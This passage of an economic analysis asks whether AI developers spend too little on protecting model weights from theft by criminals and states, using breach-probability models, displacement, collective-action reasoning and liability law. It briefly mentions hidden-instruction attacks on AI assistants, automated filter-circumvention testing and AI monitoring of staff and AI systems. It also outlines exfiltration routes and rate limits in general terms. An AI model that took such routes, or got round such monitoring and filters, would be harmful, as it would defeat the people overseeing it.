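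The response to the Conficker worm, which had infected between 9 and 15 million computers at its peak in early 2009, suggests that companies behave roughly as the model predicts. The worm did little damage to the infected computers but used them to attack others. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams say in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security* that many large offices were slow to clean their machines because cleaning would have cost them more than the worm was costing them. Almost four years after the worm appeared, 1.7 million computers were still infected.

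### The shortfall depends on how well security works

The square root comes from setting β to 1. For other values of β, α*z* + 1 is proportional to (1 + γ)^(1/(β + 1)). If β is 3, it grows with the fourth root of the total loss, and society's best spending rises even more slowly as γ increases.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the choice of family. Suppose that every $18,300 of security halves the chance of a breach, again starting from 64%. A company with a potential loss of $400,000 still does best to spend about $60,000, as in the original example. If the total loss is twice as large, the best amount for society is exactly one more halving, which costs another $18,300. The shortfalls are much smaller with this family.

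| γ | Shortfall in the 2015 example | Shortfall if every $18,300 halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 23% |
| 10 | 86% | 51% |
| 100 | 96% | 67% |

To tell which column applies, someone would need to know how much the company's spending reduces the chance of a breach, as well as its potential loss and how much it spends. In the second case, $60,000 lowers that chance to about 7% instead of 40%, so the company's self-interest has already led it to remove most of the risk.

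Willemson's idea that a fixed sum might buy complete safety leads to more extreme answers. Suppose risk falls in a straight line as spending rises, reaching zero at a cost of *b*. If the company expects to lose more than *b*, it buys complete safety, and there is no shortfall however large γ is. If it expects to lose less than *b*, it buys nothing. Society may still want complete safety, in which case the shortfall is 100%. Security that comes in large steps, such as moving the weights to an isolated data centre, can cause similar jumps in the shortfall.

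Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume that either of the original families of breach functions describes a real situation. External costs raise the best level of spending, and this general result holds for any smooth breach function with diminishing returns. A claim that a developer spends 86% too little depends on much more than that, and no evidence exists to support it for model weights.

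### Protection that moves the attack elsewhere

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of attacks, but real attackers can choose a different victim. If a burglar is going to rob one house on a street, a better lock protects the owner who buys it partly by sending the burglar next door. Each owner then has a reason to buy more locks than the street as a whole needs.

Shim's doctoral dissertation, *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (2010), applies this reasoning to computers. Companies spend too little on protection against viruses and other untargeted attacks, because that protection helps everyone by keeping computers from infecting each other. They spend too much on protection against targeted attacks such as hacking, which can harm other companies by making them more attractive targets.

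Shim also looked at Korean business surveys from 2007 and 2008 and found that companies that had experienced targeted attacks invested less in security than those that had experienced untargeted ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that companies overspend on defending against targeted attacks, but it doesn't refute it, since a company could spend less than others and still spend more than is best for society.

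A made-up example shows how the incentive could work for AI. Two developers have equally good models, and a thief will try once to steal one of them, with a 60% chance of success. A theft would cost the victim $10 billion and outsiders another $10 billion. If the thief is equally likely to choose either developer, each expects to lose $3 billion.

Now suppose the first developer spends $500 million to become slightly harder to rob, so the thief targets the second instead. The first developer's expected loss falls from $3 billion to zero, but the world's expected loss from theft is still 60% of $20 billion, or $12 billion, and the world has also paid $500 million for security. The second developer has a strong incentive to match the spending, and if it does, the thief is again equally likely to choose either one.

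Whether the combined $1 billion was worth spending depends on how much harder the theft has become. If the chance of success has dropped to 50%, the world saves $2 billion. If it has dropped only to 59%, the world saves $200 million and has wasted the other $800 million. Each developer is also worse off than before, but neither can stop spending alone without becoming the easier target.

Displacement and external costs push in opposite directions, and a simple condition shows which is stronger. Suppose that extra security makes a theft from one developer less likely, but that a share *d* of the thefts it prevents happen at other developers instead and do the same total harm. Each prevented theft saves the developer *L* and saves the world (1 − *d*) × (1 + γ) × *L*. The developer therefore spends too little if

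(1 − *d*) × (1 + γ) > 1, which means *d* < γ / (1 + γ)

The developer spends too much only if displacement exceeds 50% when γ is 1, or 90% when γ is 9. Displacement below those levels still reduces the shortfall. With a γ of 9 and displacement of 80%, a prevented theft is worth only twice as much to the world as to the developer. In the 2015 example, that would lower the best level of spending for society from $406,000 to $126,000.

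The opposite effect is also possible. Pym and colleagues assume that attackers can see how vulnerable companies are on average, but not which ones are weak. Attackers keep joining in until the expected reward from another attack no longer covers its cost. When one company improves its security, attacks become slightly less profitable, so some attackers give up and every company benefits. A single company ignores the benefit to the others and spends too little, even if it would bear all the harm from a successful attack on itself. The assumption suits criminals who send the same fraudulent email to millions of people. It suits weight theft less well, because a thief has only a few companies to study and can learn a lot about each.

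### Would a thief switch between AI developers?

Displacement is most likely if several developers have similar models and the thief would accept any of them and can tell whose security is weakest. A criminal group that wants any leading model for fraud might fit this description, and a state with one well-placed insider to recruit might too.

Better security at one developer is less likely to push thieves toward another if the first is clearly ahead. When Anthropic first announced Mythos Preview, a thief who wanted its hacking ability couldn't simply have stolen an equivalent from a less careful company, so displacement would have offset little of the benefit of better security at Anthropic. The same is true of a secret internal model that is far better at AI research than anything its rivals have.

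A major state may not have to choose between developers, and if it already targets all of them, it can't move its attack to another one. RAND attributes more than 100 operations a year to the top states, and at that rate a state could try every leading developer several times. The distillation campaigns of 2026 also targeted several developers at once, not just the one that was easiest to copy.

But one developer's security may still do little for society if the others are weak. Suppose a state tries to steal equally good models from four developers, with an independent 60% chance of success at each. Its chance of stealing at least one is 97.4%. If one developer halves its risk to 30%, that chance falls only to 95.5%. If the first stolen copy does all the harm, the developer has cut its own risk by 30 percentage points but everyone else's by only about two. This has the same effect as 94%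 displacement, and γ would have to exceed about 15 for the developer to be spending too little.

If all four developers halve their risk together, the chance of at least one theft falls to 76%. If each starts with a risk of only 5%, one developer that halves its risk alone lowers the overall chance by 2.1 percentage points out of a possible 2.5. Good security at one company is therefore worth more to society when its rivals are secure too.

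The calculation assumes that a second stolen model adds nothing, but it might be better at some tasks or reveal different research ideas. Developers also have less incentive to overspend than the example of the two companies suggests. If a thief steals a rival's equally good model and uses it to compete, every developer loses some of its lead, including the one that paid for better security. Displacement therefore saves that developer less than its full $10 billion.

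Displacement is a good reason to doubt that a developer with several close rivals spends far too little on securing its older models, but a weak reason to doubt that a developer spends far too little on securing a model that is well ahead of the others.

### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Competition for customers can also push spending up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, which use the AI in their own products. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot to answer questions about cancelled bookings. Both the provider and the companies can spend money to prevent accidents, such as the chatbot giving bad legal advice. The equation for how spending reduces these accidents has the same form as one of the Gordon-Loeb breach functions.

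The competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and it doesn't count their loss. If the companies' products are similar enough, they spend too much even after counting consumers' gains from cheaper products. With four companies, this happens once similarity exceeds two-thirds on a scale from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical products). This calculation leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers, and Tsoy shows in an appendix that including it can raise or lower the best level of spending. Safety spending prevents some accidents, but it also makes AI cheaper to use, so companies may use it more and cause other accidents. The best level rises if safety spending can prevent most of the harm.

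The provider tends to have the opposite problem and spend too little. Its spending makes the AI safer for all its customers, but it keeps only part of the benefit because it has to bargain with each of them over the price. In one case, the provider charges a fixed subscription and keeps half the gain from each deal, and the benefit grows with the square root of its spending. It then invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

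AI developers are the providers in this model, so it gives more support to the view that they underspend than to the view that they overspend. Something similar could apply to weight security. A bank that builds its services on a developer's AI model may benefit if the weights are hard to steal, but the developer can't charge the bank for all of that benefit. The comparison is loose because Tsoy studies ordinary accidents and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

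A developer also affects the risk of theft through decisions that never appear in its security budget. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the Gordon-Loeb model to a company that chooses how widely to use AI as well as how much to spend on protecting it. In this model, the chance of a breach is

use of AI / (use of AI + security spending)

so a company that doubles its use has to double its security spending just to keep the risk the same. When breaches also hurt outsiders, there are more situations in which society would want the company to use less AI. Choi is concerned with companies that use AI, not with those that develop it, but a developer faces a similar choice. It can give more employees access to the weights, or store copies in more data centres. A developer that ignored outsiders might spend a reasonable amount on security and still take too much risk by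 copying its weights too freely.

### When a thief gives up

Good enough security might deter a thief. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study this in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses its security, then the attacker sees it and decides how much effort to put into finding a weakness.

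The defender finds and fixes weaknesses at a rate *m*. If the attacker finds one first, it benefits until the defender repairs the damage, which happens at a rate *r*. The attacker's best response leads to

chance of a successful attack = 1 − √(*m* × *r* / θ)

where θ is larger if the attacker gains more from success or finds weaknesses more quickly, and smaller if its efforts cost more. Once *m* × *r* reaches θ, the attacker does best by not trying at all. Before that point, an attacker may respond to better security by working harder, but its chance of success still doesn't rise.

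Majumdar and Chavan's model is about attacks on AI systems in use, such as hidden instructions in a document that trick an AI assistant. It has only one defender, and nobody else gets hurt. Applying it to weight theft requires changing the meaning of *r*, because nobody can repair a theft by taking back the copy. The nearest equivalent is the rate at which the stolen model goes out of date, which the developer can't control. The developer can then choose only how quickly to find and fix weaknesses.

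In the paper's illustrative units, *m* and *r* both start at 1, θ is 4 and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the attacker benefits. Suppose raising *m* by one costs 1.5. A developer that counts only its own loss spends about 1.2 and accepts a one-in-three chance of theft. If γ is 1, the best amount for society is 4.5, just enough to make the thief give up, so the developer underspends by 74%.

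Unlike in the Gordon-Loeb examples, the shortfall stays at 74% for any higher value of γ, because more security achieves nothing once the thief has given up. If deterrence is possible, people who agree that γ is above 0.5 can therefore agree on how much the developer in this example should spend, even if one thinks γ is 1 and another thinks it is 100.

The thief's motivation matters a great deal, though. If the thief is a state that values the weights ten times as highly, θ rises from 4 to 40. Making it give up would then cost 58.5 instead of 4.5, and would be worthwhile for society only if γ were at least 14. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that a thief who gives up on one developer may go after another.

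## Why is protection weakest against states, and is that underinvestment?

A state can attack a developer in ways that few criminal groups can. It can save up software flaws that nobody else knows about and use them on an important target, recruit an employee or plant an agent at the company, and tamper with equipment before the developer buys it. Defences against these methods are expensive and hinder research, so a developer that spends sensibly may still protect itself well against criminals but poorly against states.

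### What it takes to stop a state

Many defences against criminals are cheap compared with what they protect. A developer can give its staff physical security keys, install software updates promptly and require two people to approve any copying of the weights. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, a $20 million measure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points.

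Stopping a state takes more disruptive measures. RAND's 2024 study recommended that developers move all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to the weights. For the longer term, it suggested completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave them, and hardware that would let people use a model without being able to copy it. An isolated network slows research because researchers can't download a new software tool directly and have to wait for someone to inspect it.

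Partial measures may achieve little, because an attacker looks for the easiest way in. Suppose a state could steal the weights through a hacked laptop, a bribed employee, a compromised supplier or a break-in at a data centre. Each route would work 60% of the time, and the state has time to try only one. If the developer closes three routes, the chance of theft is still 60%, and closing the fourth reduces it to zero. In practice, closing some of the routes usually helps more than this, since a state may be good at only some of them. Still, this is one reason security against states tends to improve in large steps rather than along the smooth curves of the Gordon-Loeb model.

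Some useful defences are cheaper. The weights of a leading model fill a large file, so a developer can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves its systems. If the file is two terabytes and a thief can slip out only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft takes 200 days. Anthropic described early limits of this kind in May 2025, when it announced more than 100 security controls. Such limits work best for a model that only the company's staff use. A public service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly four terabytes of text, which gives a thief more traffic to hide in. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

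### A step that costs $5 billion

Suppose a developer could protect its model against ordinary state operations for $5 billion, including the cost of slower research, and that this would cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the protection reduces its expected loss by $2 billion, which is less than the protection costs, so the developer declines. If the theft would also do $90 billion of harm to other people, the protection reduces society's expected loss by 20% of $100 billion, or $20 billion, which is four times its cost.

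The table adds a cheaper step and a more expensive one. All the costs and reductions are invented.

| Step | Cost | Fall in the chance of theft | Saving for the developer | Saving for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop criminals | $0.2 billion | 15 points | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Stop ordinary state operations | $5 billion | 20 points | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Stop top-priority state operations | $20 billion | 10 points | $1 billion | $10 billion |

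The developer buys only the first step, but society wants the second as well. Neither wants the third, so leaving it out is not underinvestment, even though this leaves the model exposed to the most dangerous thieves.

Whether a step is worth buying depends on how the loss from a theft compares with

break-even loss = cost of the step / fall in the chance of theft

For the middle step, the break-even loss is $5 billion divided by 0.2, or $25 billion. A developer with a private loss above that would pay for the step without outside help. $25 billion is a little under 2% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, so a leading developer could plausibly have that much at stake. If the social cost is below $25 billion, the step isn't worth its cost to society either. The developer therefore underinvests only if its private loss is below $25 billion and the social cost is above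 it.

The step is worthwhile for society if γ exceeds 1.5, or 2.3 if $8 billion of the developer's loss is a gain to rivals and customers. The earlier illustrative estimates of γ fall on both sides of these thresholds. A γ of 9 gives the $100 billion social cost used here. A γ of 1.2 gives $22 billion, so the step would save society $4.4 billion, less than the $5 billion it costs.

Whether the developer underinvests depends just as much on how far the step reduces the chance of theft. With a private loss of $10 billion and a social cost of $100 billion, the developer would pay $5 billion only if the step cut that chance by more than 50 percentage points, while society would pay it for a cut of more than five. Someone who thinks the step would cut the chance by only two or three points, because a determined state would get in anyway, can accept the high estimate of external harm and still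 deny that the developer underinvests.

Good security may also outlast the model it first protects. If an isolated data centre protects three models in a row, each with the same private loss and the same fall in risk, the developer avoids $6 billion in expected losses and would pay for the data centre out of self-interest. Running costs would reduce this benefit, but a developer that expects to keep building valuable models has a stronger incentive than the calculation for one model suggests.

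A shortfall is also more likely because theft by a state that keeps its copy secret may cost the developer much less than the $10 billion average. If the theft would cost only $4 billion, the step would save the developer just $800 million. Outsiders may suffer less too, but a state with enough chips could still use the model to speed up the AI race.

Second, part of security's cost to the developer may be a transfer to rivals. If a security step costs the developer $5 billion, but $2 billion of that is profit that moves to rivals because its research slows, society loses only $3 billion. For a developer in a close race, this lost profit could be one of the largest costs. A company three months ahead that works 10% more slowly than its rival loses its lead in 30 months. If both companies slow down equally, neither gains on the other, though customers still wait longer for better models.

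### Where self-interest runs out

A former member of Anthropic's security team gave an early version of the argument for a shortfall in a February 2024 talk. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, and thought that their good reasons to protect valuable property might take them to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but not to SL5. Reaching SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget and require up to five years of research. A company that spent this much would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

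The speaker warned that the estimate of a third was only a guess, but it is enough to show the problem. For a developer that spends $30 billion a year, a third is $10 billion. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, it would break even only if the spending prevented a theft that was otherwise certain to happen every year. If the theft would cost society $100 billion, the spending would be worthwhile for society as long as it lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points.

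The guess may be too high for today's developers, which have grown a great deal since early 2024. Some security costs, such as designing an isolated network, don't grow in proportion to the company, though others do, such as guarding data centres and checking the backgrounds of staff. A larger company also has more to lose from a theft. Growth could therefore have made SL4 worth buying for a company that would have turned it down in 2024.

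SL5 raises a different problem. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it, so underinvestment here would mean spending too little on the research that would make it possible. Suppose one developer pays to design a chip that keeps weights from leaving a data centre. If other developers can buy the chip too, they benefit without having paid for the research. Each company then has a reason to wait for another to do it, even if the chip would be worth its cost to the industry as a whole.

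### When rivals have similar models

A state that can't steal one company's model may be able to steal another that is just as good. Suppose a state tries to steal equally good models from three developers, with an independent 60% chance of success at each. Each developer can buy the $5 billion step, which lowers its own risk to 40%. A theft costs the victim $10 billion. The first theft also does $90 billion of harm to outsiders, and later thefts add none.

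| Developers that buy the step | Chance of at least one theft | Total cost of the steps | Saving for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | None | None |
| One | 90.4% | $5 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Two | 85.6% | $10 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Three | 78.4% | $15 billion | $19.7 billion |

Society loses slightly if only one developer buys the step but gains $4.7 billion if all three do, which makes this a collective-action problem.

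Developers could promise to buy the step if their rivals do, but that would solve only part of the problem. Buying the step saves each developer only $2 billion, whatever its rivals do, so a selfish developer would sign the agreement and then break it unless somebody checked. But a developer that cares about outsiders may sincerely want everyone to have strong security and still be right not to pay for it alone.

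Leading developers use this reasoning in their own policies. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, because one company's protection does much less good if others don't match it. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

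Anthropic changed its policy in this direction in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if a careful developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic says no developer has faced this situation yet, but that it seems likely enough to prepare for.

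The argument is weakest for a developer that is well ahead, and Anthropic accepts this. If Anthropic has a model that passes its threshold for speeding up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It may rarely be able to show such a lead, as Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

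One company's example might also persuade others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If one developer bought the $5 billion step and this led the other two to buy it, the first developer's decision would be worth $19.7 billion to society rather than $4.9 billion.

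This is less likely to work for weight security than for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published safety policy but can't easily tell whether a company has isolated its network, and the company has good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret. Competition for staff might even weaken security, because talented researchers may prefer an employer whose rules don't slow them down.

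### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry at two points: when a model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical or biological weapons, and when AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. At the second point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even groups backed by leading states won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. The developer would have to protect against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. If rival countries joined such a regime and it was enforced, developers could treat them as less of a threat.

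In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. The threshold is met when AI capabilities are improving, or will soon improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

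Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach SL4. Its own plan is to fund and complete "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious research into ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The plan sets no budget and no security level that the research must achieve. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision when it made the announcement.

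Anthropic has already finished another part of the plan, an automated system for finding ways around the filters that stop people from getting help with biological weapons through its service. It completed the system in October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This shows that the company can meet a difficult safety goal early when it has a clear technical path, although the system does nothing to stop a thief from taking the weights.

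Anthropic says that meeting the goals in its safety roadmap requires teams across the company to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and that this work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes the goals partly to create pressure to meet them. This fits the idea that a developer's ordinary incentives produce too little safety work, though weight security is only one of the goals Anthropic was writing about.

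### Protection in practice

It is easier to find out what developers intend than how well their defences work. Anthropic's current security standard covers sophisticated criminals but leaves out some of the people a state would be most likely to use. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied the standard, Anthropic widened this exclusion from "highly sophisticated" insiders compromised by a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

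Anthropic gave a reason other than cost. The standard was meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unprotected model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through a theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. This argument was reasonable for the models of the time, but it gives less weight to the possibility of one insider handing the weights to a state that then loses control of them. It is also weaker for models that can speed up AI research, because a state could gain a great deal by keeping such a model to itself.

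The available staffing figures are old. According to the 2024 talk, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people, and the company planned to double it soon. It is unclear from these totals how many of them protect the weights. Developers rarely publish what they spend on protecting weights, so that spending usually can't be compared with what they or society would lose from a theft.

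Outside evaluators may eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic has given organisations including METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Such access can help an evaluator check whether a company follows its own security rules, but finding out whether a spy agency could get past them requires a different kind of test.

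Anthropic's delay in training its next base model is still the clearest sign that a developer is willing to make sacrifices for security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended) than it had at the time. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

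The delay may cost Anthropic less than the earlier illustration of almost $1 billion a month suggests, because a delay in training need not delay the release by as much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the pause would delay dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished training other models and planned to use its computing power to improve those anyway.

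These doubts make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss for security. They also suggest that a developer might be able to gain time for security work without losing much. But Lifland's estimate is about dangerous abilities, and Anthropic could still lose sales if a pause of a few weeks delayed a profitable model.

### Other reasons for weak protection

Protection against states might be weak simply because it is so hard. The United States had strong reasons to protect the design of its F-35 fighter, but Chinese hackers stole some of the plans, partly by attacking less secure companies that worked on the aircraft. Hackers linked to China also stole about 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including information that people had given to obtain security clearances. If the US government couldn't prevent these thefts, an AI company may not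 be able to prevent similar ones.

Both examples are less conclusive than they look. The personnel office's inspector general had warned about poor security for years, so the theft doesn't show that good security would have failed. The F-35 theft may itself have involved an externality, since a small supplier that loses the plans for a fighter harms the whole country but bears only a small part of that harm.

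The technology industry's past progress suggests that protection is achievable. Phones and computers are much harder to hack than they were in 2000, partly because manufacturers added special chips that keep passwords and keys safe even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the device. The speaker in 2024 thought that similar hardware could protect weights, and that developing it would take a great deal of money and skilled work but no new fundamental science. Weights are also easier to protect than other secrets in some ways, because they are in one large file that most employees don't need to copy to do their jobs.

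Attackers have improved too, though. Some commercial spyware can take over a phone by sending a message the owner never opens. AI companies also depend on many outside suppliers of chips, software and data centre equipment, and a flaw in any of their products might let a state in. It is therefore plausible that SL4 is achievable but SL5 still isn't. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows that specialists are working on SL5, but it doesn't prove that anyone can build a system that meets the standard.

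Developers may also lack people or time. Few engineers know how to defend a large AI company against an intelligence service. If developers mainly hire them from each other, higher pay makes one company safer and another less safe. Higher pay can also attract people from banks, cloud companies and governments, but they need time to learn the new systems. Anthropic's pause suggests that time is a limit, because the company would not have needed to stop training for lack of protection if it could have bought that protection immediately.

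A developer may also not know how large the threat is. It can hire professional hackers to test its defences, but those hackers can't legally bribe its employees or break into its suppliers. Only governments know much about what the best state attackers can do. If a developer thinks the $5 billion step would lower its chance of losing the weights by 20 points, when the true figure is 60, it will turn down a step that would save it $6 billion. Better information would solve this problem even if the developer cared only about itself, though the result looks like underinvestment caused by external costs.

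### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different behaviour, so better evidence could separate them.

| Explanation for weak protection | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers ignore harm to others | They turn down measures that work because of the cost, and adopt them when someone else pays |
| Nobody can stop a determined state | Well-funded defences still fail tests by government hackers |
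| There are too few specialists | Well-paid security jobs stay empty for a long time |
| Developers don't understand the threat | They strengthen their defences soon after seeing secret intelligence, without any change in who pays |
| Rivals' weak security makes spending pointless | Developers buy more protection once they can confirm that rivals have done so |

Another test is whether security improves as AI companies become more valuable. If developers spend mainly to protect their own profits, their security should improve as those profits grow, but even a company ten times as valuable would still be vulnerable if the main obstacle is the lack of an effective defence. Anthropic has become far more valuable and has paused training to improve its security. This fits the first explanation, but one company's decision could have many causes.

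Knowing which measures developers have left out would also help. If a company hasn't taken cheap precautions against criminals, haste or bad management is a more likely explanation than external costs, because those precautions would save the company more than they cost. The best evidence of underinvestment would be an internal document in which a developer considered an effective measure against states, estimated its cost, and rejected it because the benefits would go mainly to other people.

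No such document is public. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's policy, in which the company recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but won't promise to reach it alone. This suggests that Anthropic thinks the protection would be worth its cost to society if the whole industry paid for it. Because of the collective-action problem, the policy doesn't prove that Anthropic should pay for SL4 alone. It also doesn't prove that Anthropic could reach SL4 quickly if it tried.

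Underinvestment therefore explains the absence of SL4 more convincingly than the absence of SL5. Developers can already buy many of the measures that SL4 needs, but these measures slow research, which gives developers a strong commercial reason not to adopt them. Uncertainty about whether any defence would work is enough to explain why nobody has SL5, though developers may still be spending too little on finding out. If Anthropic decides in January to extend its delay because the defences aren't ready, that would suggest that time and technology are the main limits. If it starts training while admitting that it still can't stop a state, and gives competition as the reason, the case for underinvestment would be stronger.

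## Could liability, insurance or taxes make the developer pay?

The hypothetical developer turns down a $5 billion defence against ordinary state operations because it would save the developer only $2 billion, even though it would save society $20 billion. If the developer had to pay for harm to other people, the defence would save it more, and it might buy it. A court could make the developer pay after an attack, an insurer could charge it a premium that reflects the risk, or a government could tax the risk directly. These payments reduce the social cost only if expecting them leads the developer to take more care beforehand, as with the factory's burst tank.

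### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a thief uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The thief may be a foreign spy agency that no court can reach, so the patient's family sues the developer.

In the United States, the family would probably rely on negligence, the part of tort law (the law on compensating people for injuries) that deals with carelessness, including careless storage. Products liability, which makes companies pay for defective products, wouldn't help because the model was stolen. As Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, products liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide that Ramakrishnan co-wrote, covers both harm people use a model to inflict and harm the model inflicts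 itself.

The family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. People generally have a duty not to carelessly create a risk of physical harm, even if the harm comes through someone else's crime. Judges exempt some ordinary businesses from this duty. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that their customers have driving licences. But judges often refuse to grant an exemption when a criminal steals something dangerous and the harm is severe and easy to foresee. Ramakrishnan cites the case of Robert Stevens, who died in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2008 that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

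The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. A shop that lost a week's sales because hackers had shut down its supplier might get no compensation. Since hacking often does financial rather than physical damage, developers could avoid paying for much of the damage.

Next, the family would have to prove that the developer was at fault. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that economists still use, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By this test, the developer is careless if it refuses the $5 billion defence, which would save society $20 billion, but not if it refuses a $20 billion defence that would save $10 billion. A perfectly informed court would therefore penalise the developer only for spending too little on security.

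A real jury would hear experts disagree about how well each defence works, and it would probably look at what other developers do. If none of them has reached SL4, a developer without it may not look careless, but the jury could still find it liable. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. The family could also point out that Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models.

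Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages if a developer causes a catastrophe without a precaution that a comparable rival was using. The first developer to isolate its network would then increase the legal risk for every rival that didn't. But this could give developers a reason to agree quietly that none of them will go first.

The family must prove both that the developer was at fault and that better security would have prevented the theft. If the thief was a state, the developer has a good argument that the spies would have got in anyway. Courts sometimes make it easier to prove causation. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. The thief's crime also doesn't automatically excuse the developer if the risk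 of such a crime is what made its security careless.

Finally, the family would have to link the attack to the stolen model. A developer can log what people ask its own service to do, but not what they ask a stolen copy to do. Even if investigators identify the model, the developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded with an open-weight one. If that is true, the theft added no harm in this case and the developer shouldn't have to pay.

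Some women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later they couldn't tell which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. If the victims of an AI attack couldn't tell which stolen model was used, a court might similarly divide the damages among the developers whose models had been stolen. It would also have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to models that anyone could download.

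Nobody can sue over a theft that hasn't been discovered, and liability can discourage a developer from looking for one. Ramakrishnan warns that when a company investigates its own risks, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. A security test that finds a weakness proves that the developer knew about it, and an engineer who investigates strange network traffic may uncover a theft that nobody else would have noticed. Ramakrishnan suggests larger damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, but this works only if someone else eventually discovers the harm.

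New legislation may not fill these gaps. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits a model that goes wrong by itself, but it doesn't clearly cover a stolen model that attacks a hospital because the thief told it to. The hospital attack's victims would probably still need negligence law.

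### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A court doesn't have to judge whether the developer's security was adequate, though the victim must still prove what caused the harm. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying it to AI.

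One precedent is similar to weight theft. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storehouse near Anchorage and blew it up to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's supreme court held the company storing the explosives strictly liable, even though criminals had set them off on purpose. A developer could argue that weight theft is different because the thief takes the weights elsewhere and may use them months later.

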